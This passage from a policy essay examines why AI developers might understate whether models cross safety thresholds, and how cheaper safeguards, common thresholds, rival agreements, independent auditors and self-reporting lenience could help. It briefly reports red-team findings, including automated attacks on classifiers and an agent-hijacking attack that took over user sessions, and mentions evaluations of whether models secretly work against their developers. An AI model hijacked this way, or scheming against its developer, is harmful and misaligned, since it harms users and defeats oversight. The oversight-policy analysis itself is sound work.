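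Statistics can't replace those records. The seven cases in the table above are far too few for a bunching test, and even ranking them by cost would prove little. Developers declined to concede the threshold in three of the seven. Because OpenAI conceded it for Astra, probably the most expensive case, those refusals can include at most two of the three most expensive. If cost played no part, a match at least that good would occur by chance 13 times in 35, or 37% of the time. Refusals in exactly the three most expensive cases would have been suggestive, since that pattern would occur by chance only once in 35 times.

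## Ways to make an honest concession cheaper

If the losses from conceding a threshold influence developers' findings at all, reducing those losses should make the findings more honest. Some proposals would make the required safeguards cheaper or spread the burden across rivals. Others would attach fewer consequences to the finding, let outsiders make it, or reward companies that report their own failures. California and the leading developers have begun to involve outsiders, but the developer still decides whether its model has crossed a threshold.

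### Cheaper safeguards

Each company now builds and tests its own classifiers. Sharing training examples and test attacks would help small developers most, because building and testing a classifier costs them nearly as much as it costs a large company.

Testing is already getting faster. In October 2026, Anthropic reported building an automated system for attacking its biological classifiers. Anthropic compared the system with outside testers on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human testing had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, so other companies would want to repeat it before relying on such a system.

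If every company used the same classifier, though, one jailbreak could work everywhere. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing the training material and each building their own classifier, although the classifiers might still share some blind spots. Each company would have to build its own probe anyway, the part that takes the least compute, because Anthropic's probe works on numbers inside one particular model.

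Trusted access would cost each developer fewer sales if developers accepted each other's vetting. A hospital that had passed one company's checks could then use the restricted abilities of several models. But one mistaken approval would give an attacker access to all of them. To limit this risk, developers could share the identity check and a list of withdrawn approvals, while each still monitored its own customers.

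The cost of protecting weights against states is harder to reduce. Governments could help by vetting staff, supplying encryption equipment or paying for secure data centres, as in the IFP proposal. Critics could fairly call this a subsidy for some of the world's richest companies, although taxpayers could pay for only the extra security. A developer might still hesitate to depend on this help because the government could use it as leverage, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests.

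### Common thresholds

Even with cheaper safeguards, a developer that concedes its model has crossed a threshold can lose customers to one that doesn't. A common threshold would make developers with similar models add safeguards at the same point. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to set one, starting from the harm a model is expected to add.

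The expected annual harm from each kind of attack is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed and each success does $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If a model raises the attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 10%, the expected harm becomes $1.2 billion, so the model adds $700 million a year.

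The result also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's API. The factor is lower for vetted access and can be higher for open weights. With a factor of 0.02, the model in the example would add only $14 million in harm.

Anterola and colleagues then estimate that, across the different kinds of cyberattack, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year if anyone could use it. They compare this with $1 billion, the amount of property damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what it would be with public access. Vetted access might achieve this, but only an audit could show that it did. The auditor would need to know, for example, how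 often vetting admits the wrong people and how often attackers take over approved accounts.

These dollar figures are too uncertain for a legal rule. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, and their starting estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They left out the help that AI gives defenders. Also, the $1 billion in SB 53 refers to damage from a single incident, while their total comes mostly from many small crimes.

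Their proposed threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures, however. A model would reach the lowest level if it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, using at most 100 million tokens per attempt. Higher levels would cover finding software flaws independently and breaking into hardened targets. They report these results for the lowest level:

| Model | Complete attacks | What the developer did |
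|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | Had no cybersecurity threshold |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 of 10 | Treated it as High |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Treated it as High |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | Had no cybersecurity threshold, but restricted sales |

Under this rule, OpenAI and Anthropic would both have had to add safeguards in April 2026, when they released GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. GPT-5.3-Codex would have fallen below its threshold, although OpenAI had already made the concession for that model. A company could still choose a stricter threshold, but the common one would not protect it from losing customers to a rival that met only the minimum.

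The rule is also more sensitive to luck than its designers intended. To avoid relying on one noisy result, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method they chose for calculating the interval, a single success always meets that condition. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would so cross the threshold in 40% of ten-attempt tests and 79% of thirty-attempt tests. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of attempts in advance, which at least stops a developer from running fewer attempts to avoid a success.

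They could not derive a similar threshold for biology, where developers have made most of their concessions. Tests mostly measure the early, informational steps of making a weapon, and there are no agreed tests for later steps such as stabilising and spreading it. For automated research, they would check whether a model breaks the established trend in AI progress instead of estimating harm.

No authority can yet enforce a common threshold, because SB 53 holds each developer only to its own framework. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a panel advising California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set minimum standards for every AI company. The legislature would still have to pass those standards.

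### Agreements between rivals

Companies could also promise to adopt a safeguard if their rivals do. In the two-developer game, such a promise leaves only the outcomes in which both companies concede or neither does. Williams and Freund want other companies to copy Anthropic's pledge to match better safeguards, because that could start a "race to the top". But the pledge has a cost limit, so it does least for expensive safeguards. Each company also has to know what its rivals have done. Outside evaluators could confirm this without revealing trade secrets.

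Stronger agreements could break antitrust law. If rivals jointly delay their models or withhold features, customers have less choice, even if the purpose is safety. Lawmakers could grant an exemption, as the US Congress did in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Leading companies could abuse it to keep prices high or shut out smaller competitors. To guard against this, the exemption could cover only named safeguards, exclude agreements on prices, require the terms to be public and expire unless lawmakers renew it.

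California has created a more modest forum through SB 813, which requires the state to convene AI standards working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The law lets rivals discuss standards, but it contains no antitrust exemption, so it does not protect a private deal to delay their models.

### Smaller steps and safeguards by default

Costs jump at a threshold because many duties begin at once. Suppose crossing it costs a developer $100 million. A developer whose model is just over the line saves the full amount by reporting it as just under. If the duties instead begin in five steps, at rising levels of capability, and each step costs $20 million, the same small misstatement saves only $20 million. To save more, the developer would have to understate the model's ability by several steps, which an outsider could detect more easily.

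A developer can tighten some safeguards in steps, by lowering its bandwidth limit, reducing the number of staff with access to the weights or requiring stricter vetting. Other safeguards are hard to phase in, since a network either has an outside connection or doesn't. Adding steps also creates more thresholds to dispute, and a new model may cross several of them at once.

The steps needn't depend only on capability tests. An expert group that advised California in 2025 favoured thresholds based partly on a model's commercial users and level of risk, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. A developer can't easily dispute how many customers it has. But a customer count doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, where some of the most serious dangers could arise.

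Another approach is to apply safeguards to every leading model unless the developer shows that it doesn't need them. Anthropic's old policy treated ASL-3 this way, which is why Opus 4 got the safeguards while staff were still in doubt. Under this default, inconclusive evidence no longer exempts a model from safeguards, but the developer still has an incentive to find its model safe, because doing so would save money.

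Default safeguards would burden some harmless models and block some legitimate work. These drawbacks are easiest to justify for biological classifiers, which are cheap to run and seldom affect most customers. Lawmakers could exempt small developers by using the computing and revenue limits already in state law. Isolated networks would be a poor default because they would slow research at every leading developer before anyone had shown that its models were dangerous enough to need them.

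### Letting outsiders decide

An outside assessor loses no sales when it finds a model dangerous. It can also apply the same standard to every developer, and critics can't dismiss its finding as the developer's advertising. The developer would still pay as much for safeguards, but it would no longer be the one judging whether its model is dangerous.

Government institutes already do some of the testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. The center's experts first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but when they combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, they could take over the user's session about half the time. Governments could build on this by letting such an institute decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

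Officials might be harsher on a company they dislike, and Anthropic's conflict with the Trump administration is a reason to take that risk seriously. Written criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal would limit it. Anthropic asked for much the same protections after the June order.

### How far the companies have kept their pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-level access. Anthropic has come closer to doing so. On October 15, it announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that METR can publish without prior approval and can publicly question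 any redaction Anthropic requires.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Their work is narrower, as this comparison shows:

| Company and evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | The chemical and biological part of the August Risk Report | Needs approval to publish |
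| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Four months; interviews mainly with pre-approved staff |
| OpenAI, METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal models |
| OpenAI, Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |

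Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that OpenAI has not kept its promise. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

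Under all of these arrangements, the developer still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's four agreements concern alignment and monitoring, so none would have settled whether GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity. At Anthropic, METR can publicly disagree with a finding but can't overrule it. SecureBio covers biology, where Anthropic found its closest case in Mythos 5, but has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Anthropic said it would consider expanding that access after SecureBio finishes its review.

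Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR (2026) disclosed that its published evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on State Senator Jerry McNerney's website. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that a METR employee, Rif Saurous, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies.

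Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has closer commercial ties. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay it directly for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

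Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), found that these auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Checking an AI evaluation isn't as simple as repeating a chemical measurement, but the result supports having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluators.

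### What California's laws grant

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only those on it may carry out audits related to state law. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the past year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

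Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor or accept an auditor's view of a threshold, and a developer that does so voluntarily gains little. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), offered much more protection by having courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

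That presumption would have given developers a stronger reason to seek an outside assessment, but it could have protected a careless company with a lenient certifier. The final law lets courts consider how good the audit was. It also lets the company being assessed pay its verifier as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, though a verifier could still fear losing the next contract.

The software industry group BSA objected that SB 813 sets few minimum qualifications for verifiers, and said lawmakers should first decide where verification is necessary. The state still has to write the detailed criteria, which could resolve the first objection. Newsom ordered the state to publish the criteria by May 1, 2027, and to complete key work on the auditor register by December 1, 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

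Newsom's expert panel has recommended going further by making independent testing compulsory, licensing the auditors and considering having the state assign them to companies. This would bring California closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. Even then, a developer might keep the final decision on a threshold unless the new law gave that decision to the auditor.

### Lenience for companies that report themselves

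Regulators in other industries reduce penalties for companies that disclose their own violations. Suppose a company that stays silent has a 10% chance of being caught and paying $1 million. Its expected penalty is $100,000, so it has a financial reason to come forward only if reporting costs less than that.

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had a policy of reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations. If a company finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it promptly and fixes it, the agency can waive all of the penalty that is based on the violation's seriousness. It can still recover what the company saved by breaking the law. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm don't qualify.

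Lenience alone doesn't seem to make companies report their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the disclosed violations were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself. Companies may have been using the leniency policy to settle paperwork problems while keeping quiet about worse violations.

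Pilots and other aviation staff can send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will usually impose no penalty, even if it learns of the violation another way. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. The reports help investigators find hazards before they cause a crash, but the number of reports can't show whether flying has become safer, because an increase could mean more mistakes or more honesty.

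Airlines can also get lenience by disclosing violations to the FAA, but this can fail if the lenience comes before the airline has fixed the danger. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor let it keep flying them, and they made another 1,451 flights. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

Lenience toward AI developers would work better for past failures than for new threshold findings. A regulator could reduce the penalty for a developer that reports and quickly closes a gap like Anthropic's eleven months without classifiers on contractor traffic. It could do the same for a developer that discovers its earlier tests were too weak and corrects a below-threshold finding.

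A new finding is different because its cost comes mainly from safeguards and delays. SB 53's penalties are small by comparison, so waiving them would do little to reduce that cost. A regulator could instead allow extra time to install a safeguard if the developer restricts the model in the meantime. Lenience from one authority doesn't prevent lawsuits by others. In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI and cited 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Developers that expect their disclosures to appear in such a lawsuit will have less reason to volunteer them.

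### When a cheap concession buys less safety

The easiest way to make conceding less burdensome is to require less of developers afterward, but this can leave the public less safe. Suppose strict safeguards prevent 80% of the harm from a dangerous model, but developers concede only half the time they should. The policy then prevents 40% of the harm. If weaker safeguards prevent 30% and developers always concede when they should, the policy prevents only 30%, even though developers concede twice as often. In this example, the weaker policy prevents more harm only if developers under the strict one would concede less than 37.5% of the time they should.

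Critics see this danger in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger and could have pushed others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high but releases the model anyway. A concession that does almost nothing to hold a company back may also persuade fewer people, because the company could make it for publicity.

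Anthropic's defenders can answer that a safeguard prevents nothing if the company will never apply it. If Karnofsky was right that Anthropic could not have met the old security requirements without nearly pausing, the strict policy offered much less protection than its text suggested. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards, so the rewrite gave up future protection that the company might never have put in place.

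Anthropic's later findings, which include both concessions and refusals, don't show that replacing the old promises with reporting was worthwhile. Outsiders also have to take much of that reporting on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) noted that Anthropic's February findings on automated research relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey.

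A developer can make a concession cheaper without weakening protection. A better classifier that blocks the same attacks with fewer false positives saves the developer money at no loss to the public. Taxpayers can also take over the expense of guarding a data centre, which leaves the weights just as safe. But if the developer saves money by dropping the guards, the people a stolen model could harm face more risk.
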